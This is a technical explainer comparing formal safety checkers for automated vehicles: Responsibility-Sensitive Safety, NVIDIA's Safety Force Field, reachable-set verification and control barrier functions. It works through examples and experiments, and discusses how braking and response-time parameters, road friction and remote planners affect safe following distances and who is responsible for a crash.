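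The logic also lets people prove in stages that a long manoeuvre is safe. If a lane change is safe and always leaves the car able to brake safely to the stopping place, then changing lanes and then braking is also safe. Hasuo and colleagues, who developed the extension, used this method to derive a rule for a car that must cross traffic and stop on the shoulder, with three other vehicles nearby. The rule assumes that all three keep a constant speed.

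Real drivers don't, so Eberhart and colleagues add a second fallback. The planner drives until the conditions for the pull-over manoeuvre are about to fail, and then the goal-aware fallback takes over. If another vehicle changes speed, ordinary RSS takes over from the goal-aware fallback and simply avoids a collision. Eberhart and colleagues prove two guarantees for this arrangement:

- If the other vehicles keep their speeds, the car avoids the vehicles ahead and stops in the right place.
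- If they don't, the car still avoids the vehicles ahead, provided that those behind keep a safe distance, but it may not reach the stopping place.

Control can also pass back up when conditions improve. The system might then switch back and forth, as in other Simplex designs, and here it might never finish the manoeuvre. To prevent this, Eberhart and colleagues either limit the number of switches or combine a minimum time in the fallback with a deadline after which control can't return.

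They tested the design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the car reached the stopping place in every run in which the other vehicles kept their speeds. In one run, a vehicle braked while the car was accelerating to merge in front of another vehicle. The car braked in its own lane, waited until the braking vehicle had finished slowing, and then completed the same merge. In another run the braking lasted longer, and the car merged behind instead. It reached the stopping place both times, although the proof guaranteed only that it would not crash.

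### Turning across oncoming traffic

Safety is harder to prove at junctions, because the cars can enter the crossing in different orders and each may react to the other. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) automated much of this work in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*. They studied a car turning across the path of an oncoming car when both have a green light, and asked when the turning car can safely respond by stopping as quickly as it can.

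People describe each car's position, speed and reaction timer separately, and a program combines the descriptions into one model of everything that could happen. The program then works backwards from situations where both cars are in the crossing at once to find a condition on the starting positions and speeds that rules them out. This took a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from the researchers.

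Haydon and colleagues compared the condition with eight simulations from each of 2,916 starting states. The oncoming car's behaviour ranged from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² until it detected the turning car in the crossing.

| | At least one collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true | 0 | 2,296 |
| Condition false | 558 | 62 |

The zero is consistent with the proof. The 62 states reflect how much stricter the checker is than necessary, but that count may be too high, since a ninth way of driving the oncoming car might have caused a collision in some of them. Among the 558 unsafe states, the number of simulations that ended in a collision varied widely. Scenario-based testing could easily miss a state where only unusual driving leads to a crash, but the proof covers every way of driving that the model allows.

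The condition applies only to stopping. In some states where stopping is unsafe, the turning car could clear the crossing by accelerating, but that response would need its own condition. The model also assumes that both cars keep to their lanes, that no other vehicle affects them, and that the oncoming driver brakes when they see the turning car in the way.

### Situations without a rule

All of these proofs deal with one scenario at a time, such as two cars in a lane or a turn across one oncoming car. Hasuo's theorem about compliance covers a whole drive only if a rule has been proved for every scenario the car meets. The theorem also stops applying if a new participant joins a familiar scenario. For example, a rule proved for two cars in a lane prevents every collision between those two cars but doesn't protect against a third that cuts in.

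Using a rule outside the scenario it was designed for can be dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in which the autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at a junction even with Intel's RSS library guarding it. They attribute this to the library essentially using the rule for following another car.

Hasuo acknowledges that a complete list would take enormous effort, and suggests using the rules in a checker while the list is still growing. The checker enforces the rules in the scenarios that the list covers. In other scenarios, the planner operates on a best-effort basis, without the guarantee. Refusing all the planner's actions there would not restore the guarantee, because nobody has proved that the fallback is safe in those scenarios either.

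Hasuo argues for continuing because a proved rule is permanent, so the list can only get longer. This is right about the mathematics, but a rule is useful only while its assumptions describe real traffic. Automation like that of Haydon and colleagues, and easier software proofs generally, could reduce the work that each new scenario requires. But somebody still has to think of the scenario first, and proving that every rule on a list is correct doesn't show which rules are missing.

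## How do other formal checkers decide which actions to allow?

RSS compares distances along and across the lane. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field instead compares the space and time that road users need to stop. Reachable-set verification computes every place that other road users could legally be. Control barrier functions limit how quickly a vehicle may use up its safety margin.

### Safety Force Field

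Nistér and colleagues call the fallback in Safety Force Field (SFF) the safety procedure. In the simplest case, the car brakes at least as hard as a set schedule until it stops. A second schedule gives the hardest physically possible braking. The car's claimed set is the region of space and time it could occupy while stopping in any way between these two schedules. Two claimed sets overlap only if both road users could be in the same place at the same moment while stopping.

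Every road user's one duty is to carry out the safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before claimed sets overlap and for as long as they do. Suppose one car follows another, both at 25 metres per second, with the earlier RSS values of 4 m/s² for required braking and 8 m/s² for the hardest braking. The claimed sets touch when the gap is 39.1 metres, and the rear car must then brake. If two cars approach head-on, each at that speed, the sets touch at 156 metres, the sum of the stopping distances, and both cars must brake.

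The RSS distance for the first case was 50.4 metres because it includes the response time. SFF leaves delays out of the rule, so each manufacturer has to add a margin for its own delays. Nistér and colleagues prefer this because they think a standard should constrain when a car brakes, which others can observe, rather than how fast its computers work.

The proof that nobody collides relies on a car's claimed set not growing while the car brakes within the two braking limits. The set covers every way of stopping within those limits, and as the car brakes, the ways that remain are a subset of the earlier ones. Suppose the claimed sets of two compliant cars came to overlap. Both cars must have begun their safety procedures while the sets were still apart. Neither set grew after that, so they can't have overlapped. Two cars can't collide without their claimed sets overlapping, because each set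 includes its car's present position.

To decide what counts as "at least as good", SFF uses a number P, the safety potential, which is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. One version adds up how long each car would still be moving after the first moment of overlap. If x₁ and x₂ are the states of the two cars, the chain rule of calculus splits the change in P into a part for each:

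dP/dt = (∂P/∂x₁)(dx₁/dt) + (∂P/∂x₂)(dx₂/dt).

A car that follows its safety procedure never adds to P, so P can't rise if both cars do at least as well as their procedures. Each car can therefore judge its own contribution without knowing what the other driver will do. By the same calculation, a car being followed needn't brake, because any other action is at least as good as braking.

The checker can test combinations of steering and braking in this way. According to Ng, it then picks the permitted combination that changes the planner's choice least, so it may steer onto a free shoulder when braking alone would be too sharp. If cars are close on both sides, the safety procedure, which is always allowed, may be the only action left.

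### Merging diagonally into a queue

The clearest practical difference from RSS appears in slow, dense traffic. Suppose two lanes are moving at 1 metre per second, and the ego vehicle, 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, is entering the left lane at a 15-degree angle, in front of a car in that lane. The ego vehicle's front left corner is 3 metres ahead of the other car's front bumper and 40 centimetres into that car's path. The ego vehicle's tail is still in the right lane, alongside the other car.

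The ego vehicle is at an angle, so the neighbour could roll forward 1.5 metres before touching it. Each car needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The claimed sets are far apart, so SFF lets both cars continue.

However, the two cars overlap both along the lane and across it, so RSS counts both distances as unsafe. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the ego vehicle should have stopped moving sideways before its nose entered the lane. To merge under RSS, it would first need its tail about 65 centimetres ahead of the neighbour's bumper. With the same margin in front, it would need a gap of nearly 6 metres, and there may not be one that long in a queue.

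Nistér and colleagues raise this case against any method that requires at least one of the two distances to be acceptable. They don't name RSS, but the description fits its rules for marked lanes, and the objection is sound for those rules. In car parks, RSS compares whole paths, which could in principle recognise the free space but takes more computation. SFF needs extra computation everywhere because it treats both directions together, which Ng explains is more demanding than separating them. NVIDIA runs SFF on graphics processors.

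### Whose idea was it?

NVIDIA announced SFF in March 2019, and Mobileye responded within days. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls SFF a close replica of RSS with new vocabulary. It matches RSS's dangerous situation to SFF's "unsafe situation", the proper response to the safety procedure, and the response time to "reaction time". It also says that NVIDIA approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together and then withdrew. VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Safety Force Field is mathematically designed to prevent autonomous vehicle crashes* had also noted the resemblance, pointing out that Mobileye presented RSS in October 2017.

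Mobileye is right that RSS was public first and that the two share a core. For one car following another, they give the same distance once the delay is removed. NVIDIA's introduction dates its underlying mathematical paper to 2017, but that doesn't establish when people outside the company could read it. The claim that SFF copies all five common-sense rules goes too far. RSS builds priority into its rules for crossings, while SFF handles it in a separate layer. Under SFF, a car about to hit a cyclist must brake whatever the traffic light shows, so misreading the light can't remove that requirement. Because priority is handled separately, a car can also obey SFF perfectly and still block a junction.

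Mobileye's more serious complaint, a technical one, is that no one can implement or judge such a model without an exact safety procedure. It says it found only one example in NVIDIA's paper, and that this was too simple to be useful. But the paper describes several: braking straight ahead, braking along the current steering circle, and lining up with the road while braking. NVIDIA's programming documents also include them. *Safety Force Field Workflow* uses driving straight and braking to illustrate a claimed set, and a sample program has switches for following the road and for enlarging claimed sets to cover reaction time.

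These are options, however, not a standard. NVIDIA presents this freedom as a strength because it lets one principle cover every geometry and every kind of road user. But the proof holds only if each car knows the limits of the others' claimed sets. If one maker's cars brake at 4 m/s² and another's assume 6 m/s², both can follow the principle and still collide. RSS also leaves its numbers open, but it fixes the form of the response. Mobileye therefore has the stronger argument about specification. NVIDIA has the stronger one about geometry, and Mobileye's reply doesn't discuss the diagonal merge.

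### Everywhere that others could legally be

Nistér and colleagues define the safety procedure for an inattentive pedestrian as running in any direction at full speed. The claimed set is then every place the pedestrian could get to, which control engineers call a reachable set. Checkers built on reachable sets are older than either company's model. Althoff and Dolan described one for road vehicles in 2014, and Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed the method since.

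A car moving at 10 metres per second can speed up or brake at 5 m/s² but won't exceed 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h). It will be between 7.5 and 12.4 metres from its starting point after one second, and between 10 and 26.3 metres after two. The range of possible positions has grown from about 5 metres to 16, before counting the car's length or possible lane changes. Over a long enough forecast, such sets of possible positions can cover most of the road ahead, and the checker would reject nearly every plan.

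Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid this by verifying only the part of a plan that the car needs next. Their checker works as follows:

1. It computes the areas that other road users could occupy at each moment while obeying traffic law.
2. It finds the last point on the planned path from which the car can still escape all of these areas.
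3. From that point it plans a fail-safe path, such as braking to a stop or swerving into a free lane.
4. It accepts the plan only if the fail-safe path ends in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely.

If any step fails, the car continues with the last accepted plan, including its fail-safe ending. Safety follows by induction from one plan to the next, as in Black-Box Simplex.

A checker can allow more actions if the car may swerve instead of stopping. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 28 metres. Moving a full lane sideways takes 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels about 17 metres. If the next lane is sure to be free, the car can therefore continue for about another 11 metres before it has to brake or swerve.

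Gentler fail-safe paths require a longer forecast, because the forecast must cover the whole stop. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) warns that too comfortable a fallback therefore makes the checker overcautious, and settles on 4 m/s² as a compromise.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, from the same group, calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, since they may not. Their own guarantee has a similar limit because it assumes that people follow the law. Their forecasting tool can widen its sets for a driver after it detects a violation, but this may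 be too late to prevent an accident caused by the first one.

### Four recorded drives

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, a malicious planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side, and accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car without reacting to it. The checker let the BMW continue for 7 seconds, then ran the fail-safe path, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. These experiments show that a real car can follow the fail-safe paths, but they were staged and involved few road users.

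To find out how often the checker would interfere in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four drives by a human driver along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleissheim and Munich in March 2019. Each drive took around 23 minutes. Afterwards they ran the checker on the driver's choices as if a planner had made them. On the drive with the most rejections, it made 6,157 checks and rejected 101, or 1.64 percent. Pek and Althoff then examined every rejection by hand.

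| Reason for the rejection | Checks | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | justified |
| Checker had no right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| Software failed to find an existing fail-safe path | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle left the mapped area for a car park | 7 | unjustified |

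The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. That supports the paper's conclusion that the checker isn't overly conservative, with some reservations. The 18 rejections for uncertainty may have been prudent, but the road was not necessarily dangerous at the time. If they count as false alarms, the total is 72 out of 101. The test was also a replay, so it couldn't show how the traffic behind would have reacted to the braking.

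The checker's most common false alarm came from predicting that oncoming cars would turn across the BMW's path, because it had no rule that they must give way. Adding priority rules would remove these rejections, but the checker would then depend on perception to recognise who has priority, a dependence that NVIDIA avoided in SFF.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) adds a user study with an adaptive cruise control system, in which passengers reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the checker. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to driving decisions made by a large language model.

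### The Supervisor for race cars

Racing is a hard test of permissiveness because drivers pass each other closely at the limit of their tyres' grip. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes the Supervisor, a checker built for cars in Roborace, a driverless racing competition. The Supervisor uses the RSS distances to check plans against other moving cars. A plan that avoids every other car can still be unsafe if it needs more grip than the tyres have, so the Supervisor also checks friction, the car's turning and braking limits, the walls, the race rules, and whether the plan starts at the car's current position.

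The researchers built 32 critical situations in simulation, including faults such as plans that exceeded the available grip. There is no single right moment to reject a plan when another car is involved, so they set a period in which rejection counted as correct. The Supervisor could reject the plan once the other car came within braking distance, and had to do so while full braking could still avoid a crash with a car holding its speed. It classified every case correctly and raised no alarm on data logged from a full-size race car. These results are encouraging, but neither test was demanding, because the periods allowed were generous, as Stahl and colleagues acknowledge, and the real car had kept conservative distances from others.

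A later version replaces the RSS distances with reachable sets. These soon become so large that overtaking would be impossible, so the checker removes the areas the race rules forbid, as *SupMod Rule Reach Sets* explains. For example, a driver partly alongside another must leave at least one car's width of track, so the checker removes that strip from the area the driver might occupy. To save time, it determines which rules apply now and assumes they will continue to apply. If the cars are no longer alongside a second later, the driver may be allowed to use that strip, and the checker could accept an unsafe plan.

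Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, moved a Supervisor onto a small automotive processor. Each check took 1.10 milliseconds on average and at most 1.20 in a run of 800. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once needed 1.53, so the slower chip had the better worst case. This version didn't yet check for collisions, because the processor lacked the capacity for a full check with reachable sets, so these times are a poor guide to how long the hardest part would take. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest handling limited time by computing a rough, cautious answer first and refining it for as long as time allows.

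### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function doesn't wait until the last safe moment. It gives each state a number h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The checker then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

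For the car driving at a wall, a natural choice for h is the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/(2b). When the car's acceleration is a, the distance to the wall shrinks at v, and the stopping distance grows at va/b. The condition becomes v(1 + a/b) ≤ αh, or

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The command that the checker sends on depends on the distance and on α:

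| Distance to the wall | h | Command with α = 1 per second | Command with α = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With a small α, the checker makes early, gentle corrections, while with a large α it leaves the planner alone for longer and then brakes sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with checkers based on sets alone, which typically intervene only at the boundary. The condition must hold at every instant, so a checker that runs at intervals needs a little extra margin.

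With one command and one barrier, the checker caps the acceleration. With steering, braking and several barriers, it looks for the command with the smallest squared difference from the planner's proposal among those that satisfy every condition. For most vehicle models this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind.

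The hard part is finding a suitable h. In the wall example, full braking always satisfies the condition, because h was built from what the brakes can do. With several barriers, there may be no command that satisfies every condition. One barrier might require braking for a car ahead while another rules it out because of a car close behind. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation may have no solution when safety conditions conflict with the limits of brakes or motors, and they work out where this can happen for simple systems. RSS was designed to avoid the conflict between a car ahead and a car behind.

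The smallest correction to a planned command isn't always useful. If the planner steers straight for a target behind an obstacle, the nearest safe command may be to stop in front of the obstacle, and the vehicle then stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with paths that loop endlessly.

### How the methods compare

For one car following another at 25 metres per second, with the braking rates used above, the methods give similar distances. RSS requires 50.4 metres. Pek and Althoff's formula gives 46.6 metres because it assumes that the car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. SFF and a barrier function built from the same stopping distances both give 39.1 metres before any margin for delay. Larger differences come from the other factors each method considers. For example, allowing the car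 to swerve cuts the reachable-set figure to about 6 metres if the next lane is certain to be free and the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² sideways.

| | Assumption about others | How it intervenes | Computing cost | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | They keep to set limits and make their own proper responses | Limits acceleration lengthwise and sideways | A few formulas per neighbour | Forbids the diagonal merge |
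| Safety Force Field | They act before claimed sets overlap | Chooses the allowed steering and braking closest to the planner's | Simulation in space and time, on a graphics processor | Allows the diagonal merge |
| Reachable sets | They may do anything legal | Runs the last verified fail-safe path | About 36 milliseconds per check in the Munich recordings | Rejected 1.64 percent of checks on the worst drive |
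| Control barrier functions | None built in; the designer must put limits on their motion into h | Changes the command as little as possible | One small optimisation problem per step | Depends on h and α |

The last column mixes worked examples with one measurement, because none of these tests ran all four methods on the same traffic. Designers also combine the methods. Pek and Althoff use safe following distances to decide where a fail-safe path may end. Wabersich and colleagues turn a precomputed safe set into a barrier function, which keeps the set's guarantee but lets the designer choose how early the checker starts correcting the planner.

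## How much do the rules restrict driving, and who sets their limits?

The proofs about RSS hold for any response time and any braking rates, as long as b is below B, so they don't determine which values a car should use. Those values determine how far apart cars drive. The *Parameter Discussion* for Intel's RSS library explains the default settings and presents every value as a suggestion that discussion or regulation may change.

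### From 50 metres to 146

For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the example values give a safe distance of 50.4 metres. Those values are a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car in front. The table changes one value at a time and then applies Intel's suggestions. Its last column gives how many cars one lane could carry per hour if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

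| Values | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Example values | 50.4 m | 1,640 |
| Acceleration 3.5 m/s² instead of 2 | 53 m | 1,550 |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8 | 63 m | 1,320 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 78 m | 1,090 |
| Response time 1 second instead of 0.3 | 78 m | 1,090 |
| Intel's values for the ego vehicle | 89 m | 960 |
| Intel's values for a human driver | 146 m | 600 |

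Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance. The car covers roughly 2.5 metres of that before it brakes, and most of the rest is extra braking distance from the speed it may have gained. Weak brakes add even more, because braking distance is inversely proportional to the braking rate. Reducing the rate from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s² adds 27 metres, and reducing it further to 2 m/s² adds another 55 metres.

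Intel gives the ego vehicle a response time of 1 second and other vehicles 2 seconds, because the library can't detect whether a person is driving them. The braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a German driving-school rule of thumb. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and an ordinary car can accelerate at 3.4 to 7 m/s² from low speed, so the values of 8 m/s² for braking and 3.5 m/s² for acceleration are not physical limits.

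The sideways limits depend even less on what cars can do. Intel chose them so that cars in neighbouring lanes can pass each other. Its example has two cars, each 2 metres wide and in the middle of a 3-metre lane, which leaves half a metre between each car and the lane marking. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² for 2 seconds and then brakes sideways at 0.8 m/s² drifts exactly that half metre. With a higher acceleration limit, cars driving normally in neighbouring lanes would count as too close. If the acceleration and braking limits were equal, both would have to be below about 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. The guarantee doesn't cover a neighbour who swerves harder than 0.2 m/s², which any driver can do.

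### What human drivers assume

German drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 45 metres at 90 km/h. In the RSS formula, if the ego vehicle holds its speed during the response time and both cars then brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel and the safe distance is vρ, the speed multiplied by the response time. The German gap then corresponds to a response time of 1.8 seconds.

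The German habit leaves plenty of time to react but makes no allowance for the car in front braking harder than one's own. The RSS example values are based on a very quick reaction, followed by braking half as hard as the car in front. The minimum gap under these values is smaller than the habitual one below about 77 km/h and larger above it. At 50 km/h the gap is 18 metres under RSS and 25 by habit, while at 130 km/h it is 98 and 65.

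*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends setting the limit below what the best brakes can do. Human drivers expect the car ahead to brake like an ordinary car, not a race car. A gap that allowed for race-car braking would be safe, but it would slow traffic and annoy other drivers.

One way to choose the numbers is to fit them to recordings of ordinary people driving on ordinary roads, known as naturalistic driving data. Hasuo takes the example values from a 2020 study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who used such data to calibrate the rule for following another car. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues propose another calibration method because, they argue, researchers had hardly compared safety models with the distances that drivers find safe and comfortable. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a planner built on an extended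 form of RSS, cites two analyses of the parameters on German motorways, one of following (2021) and one of overtaking (2022). One large set of driving recordings, RWTH Aachen's *highD Dataset*, contains the paths of more than 110,000 vehicles that a drone filmed at six places on German motorways, with position errors typically under 10 centimetres.

Even perfect recordings can't show what is safe, because they contain few emergencies. Someone who drives 20 metres behind the next car at 90 km/h will nearly always get home without an accident, so a checker fitted to such drivers would approve that gap.

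The same problem affects the complaint that RSS is too cautious. In *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, Ahn and Kim (2022) concluded from naturalistic data that RSS requires more space than is needed for safety, which could affect traffic flow. But a rule that allows for the worst case will always look too cautious in recordings that contain few worst cases.
Larger gaps do reduce the number of cars a lane can carry, however. In the simple calculation above, the German habit would let a lane carry about 1,820 cars an hour at 90 km/h, nearly twice as many as Intel's values for the ego vehicle. Mattas and colleagues studied this effect in a 2019 traffic simulation that compared RSS with human drivers under various parameter values.

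### Ice, slopes, bends and worn brakes

All these distances assume that b and B stay constant, but a car's braking rate depends on the road, the weather and the state of the car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman et al.) analyzes the physics that the RSS formula leaves out.

Friction limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum friction force is the coefficient of friction μ times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a hill that force is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. If the road slopes down at an angle θ, the car can therefore slow by at most

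g(μ cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.8 m/s². On a flat wet road with μ = 0.5, that comes to 4.9 m/s². On a 10 percent downhill slope it is 3.9 m/s², already less than the 4 that the example assumes. On ice with μ = 0.1, the same slope leaves no braking at all.

Bends also use up friction, since the tyres must supply the force that turns the car. A car going round a bend of 100 metres' radius at 20 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, only 3 m/s² remains for braking, because the two accelerations are at right angles and their squares add up to the square of the total (4² + 3² = 5²).

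The ego vehicle may also brake less well than its designers expect because its brakes are worn, overheated or wet from a puddle, or because its tyres are cold. The car in front may brake better than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or stickier tyres. Koopman and colleagues also list the strength of the driver's leg as a factor. Engineers can't assume that the friction coefficient μ is at most 1, since some materials exceed that. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car might brake hard on a cleared track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

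A designer could cover all of this by assuming the worst everywhere, but cars would then have to stay very far apart. For two cars at 25 metres per second, with the ego vehicle on ice and the front car on a good surface, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of more than half a kilometre. This corresponds to the ego vehicle braking at less than about 0.7 m/s². With cars that far apart, a lane would carry fewer than 180 cars an hour.

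Using that distance on a dry summer day would also distort the rules about responsibility. If another driver pulled in 300 metres ahead, the lengthwise distance would already be unsafe, so under RSS that driver would have cut in dangerously.

Half a kilometre may not be enough either. Koopman and colleagues imagine an icy valley where the front car slides down one side and up the other, then back to the bottom, and hits the ego vehicle, which can't stop on the ice. Cars and even trucks sometimes slide backwards on icy hills.

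### Small domains, each with its own proof

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive, into micro-domains with strict bounds on factors such as friction, slope and speed. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover icy hills. For each micro-domain, engineers work out the safe distance for the worst case within its bounds and prove that this distance is enough. They can also test that worst case on a real road. While driving, the car estimates the conditions and uses the distance for the matching micro-domain.

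In Koopman and colleagues' scheme, each proof shows that the car won't hit the one in front if conditions are within specified bounds. All the uncertainty is handled separately, as the probability that the car has chosen the right micro-domain. Koopman and colleagues reject putting probability distributions for friction and braking into the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also reject treating a bound that holds with 99.9 percent probability as the worst case, because that only hides the probability.

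The car can use weak evidence to choose a micro-domain. When the temperature is near freezing, it can switch to a more cautious one before it reaches a bridge, even if it hasn't detected ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it should slow sharply in case a child follows. Radio messages from other vehicles can influence the choice even when they aren't reliable enough to use as facts in a proof. Manufacturers could start with a car that drives very cautiously almost everywhere, for example below 20 km/h, and add faster micro-domains as engineers prove them.

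This makes the proofs more useful, but switching from one micro-domain to another remains a weak point. Suppose the ego vehicle is 50.4 metres behind another car at 25 metres per second when it drives onto ice and can brake at only 0.6 m/s². Even if the front car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle needs about 18 seconds of braking to restore a safe distance. If the front car brakes hard during that time, neither proof applies. The ego vehicle's safety therefore depends on predicting the ice and switching before reaching it. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing and switching between micro-domains to future work.

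Micro-domains are useful only if the car can tell them apart. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car occasionally apply its own brakes to check that they still work as expected, but it cannot test the brakes of the car in front this way.

### Making the rules less restrictive

Some of the lost space can be recovered without assuming anything new about other drivers. At 50 km/h, Intel's values for the ego vehicle give a safe distance of 41 metres, compared with 25 metres by the German habit. Much of that distance allows for the car accelerating at 3.5 m/s² throughout its response time. Intel suggests allowing cars to accelerate only up to the speed limit. A car already at the limit would then need 26 metres, almost exactly the German gap. This is a good change because the ego vehicle can enforce the restriction on itself.

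Intel is less willing to shorten the required distance just because the ego vehicle doesn't plan to accelerate. The checker would also have to account for unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope. If the formula became law, the car would have to keep the full distance regardless of its plan.

Hasuo describes a proposal by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) to let the car swerve as well as brake, which Pek and Althoff's checker also allows. Swerving helps mainly on fast roads, because the time needed to move sideways hardly depends on speed. With braking and sideways acceleration both at 4 m/s², a car at 90 km/h needs 78 metres to stop but travels only about 47 metres while it moves 3.5 metres sideways. At 45 km/h it needs about 20 metres to stop and 23 to swerve. Swerving also requires an empty lane, because a car alongside relies on the swerving car to respect the sideways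 limits.

RSS+, which Oboril and Scholl proposed in 2021, is meant to reduce risk by adjusting the balance between safety and other goals before a situation becomes dangerous. It doesn't necessarily let the car drive faster. Hasuo suggests setting different limits for cities, country roads and motorways, and for different countries. He also suggests taking turn signals into account, since other drivers have different duties towards a car that is signalling. That could make merging easier, but the ego vehicle would also have to make sure that other drivers had seen its signal.

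### A planner at the other end of a radio link

The response time becomes a practical constraint when the planner isn't in the car. Researchers at Ulm University built a test car that can send its picture of the traffic over a 5G network to a nearby server, which plans the path and sends it back. This saves computing power and energy in the car but adds a delay. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* uses RSS to decide when that delay is acceptable.

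In 500 runs, an imaginary object appeared in front of a simulated car. The car reacted within 0.319 seconds in 99 percent of cases with its own planner, and within 0.450 seconds with the remote one. With the example values for acceleration and braking, these response times give safe distances of about 51 and 56 metres at 90 km/h.

While the remote planner is in charge, the checker applies the longer response time. If the distance is too short for that, the checker tests whether the car could still switch to its own planner and respond in time. The switch takes about 0.05 seconds, which puts this second limit at about 53 metres. In the guarded state, between 56 and 53 metres, the remote planner keeps control but the car's own planner starts running at a reduced rate. Below 53 metres, the car's own planner takes over and makes the proper response. Starting the car's own planner early cut the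 average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

The researchers compared the checker with two earlier systems in six simulated scenarios, running each system ten times per scenario. The RSS version spent less time using the remote planner than a system that considered only location and connection quality and, in most scenarios, less than a system that checked the remote planner's output. The reduction was greatest at junctions. But the car also spent much less time in dangerous situations with the remote planner active. Some of that improvement results from the design of the comparison, because the researchers used RSS both to control the switching and to define danger.

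They then made eight drives on public roads in Ulm while a second car provoked dangerous situations. Seven times, the test car entered the guarded state and returned to safety without switching planners. Six times, the situation became dangerous after the car had prepared its own planner. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, with no time to prepare.

The drives show that the switching works in a real car, but the RSS guarantee doesn't fully apply. RSS defines ρ as the longest possible delay, but one reaction in a hundred is slower than the measured values. At ten planning cycles a second, this happens about once every ten seconds. The researchers argue that the next cycle will very probably be on time. That is reasonable engineering, but a proof would require a firm upper limit, or at least a few extra metres of distance to allow for a late cycle. The switching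 time is also an average. Real sensors add a further delay, so the road tests used longer response times. Without the 0.3 seconds that the researchers added to make dangerous situations easier to create, the car's own planner took about half a second to respond, which corresponds to a safe distance of 58 metres.

### Who chooses the numbers

Who is responsible for a crash also depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 50.4 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s². The ego vehicle responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rules allow, and it hits the other car. If B is 8 m/s², the front car braked harder than its limit and is responsible. If B is 12 m/s², the ego vehicle is responsible because it should have been 63 metres back.

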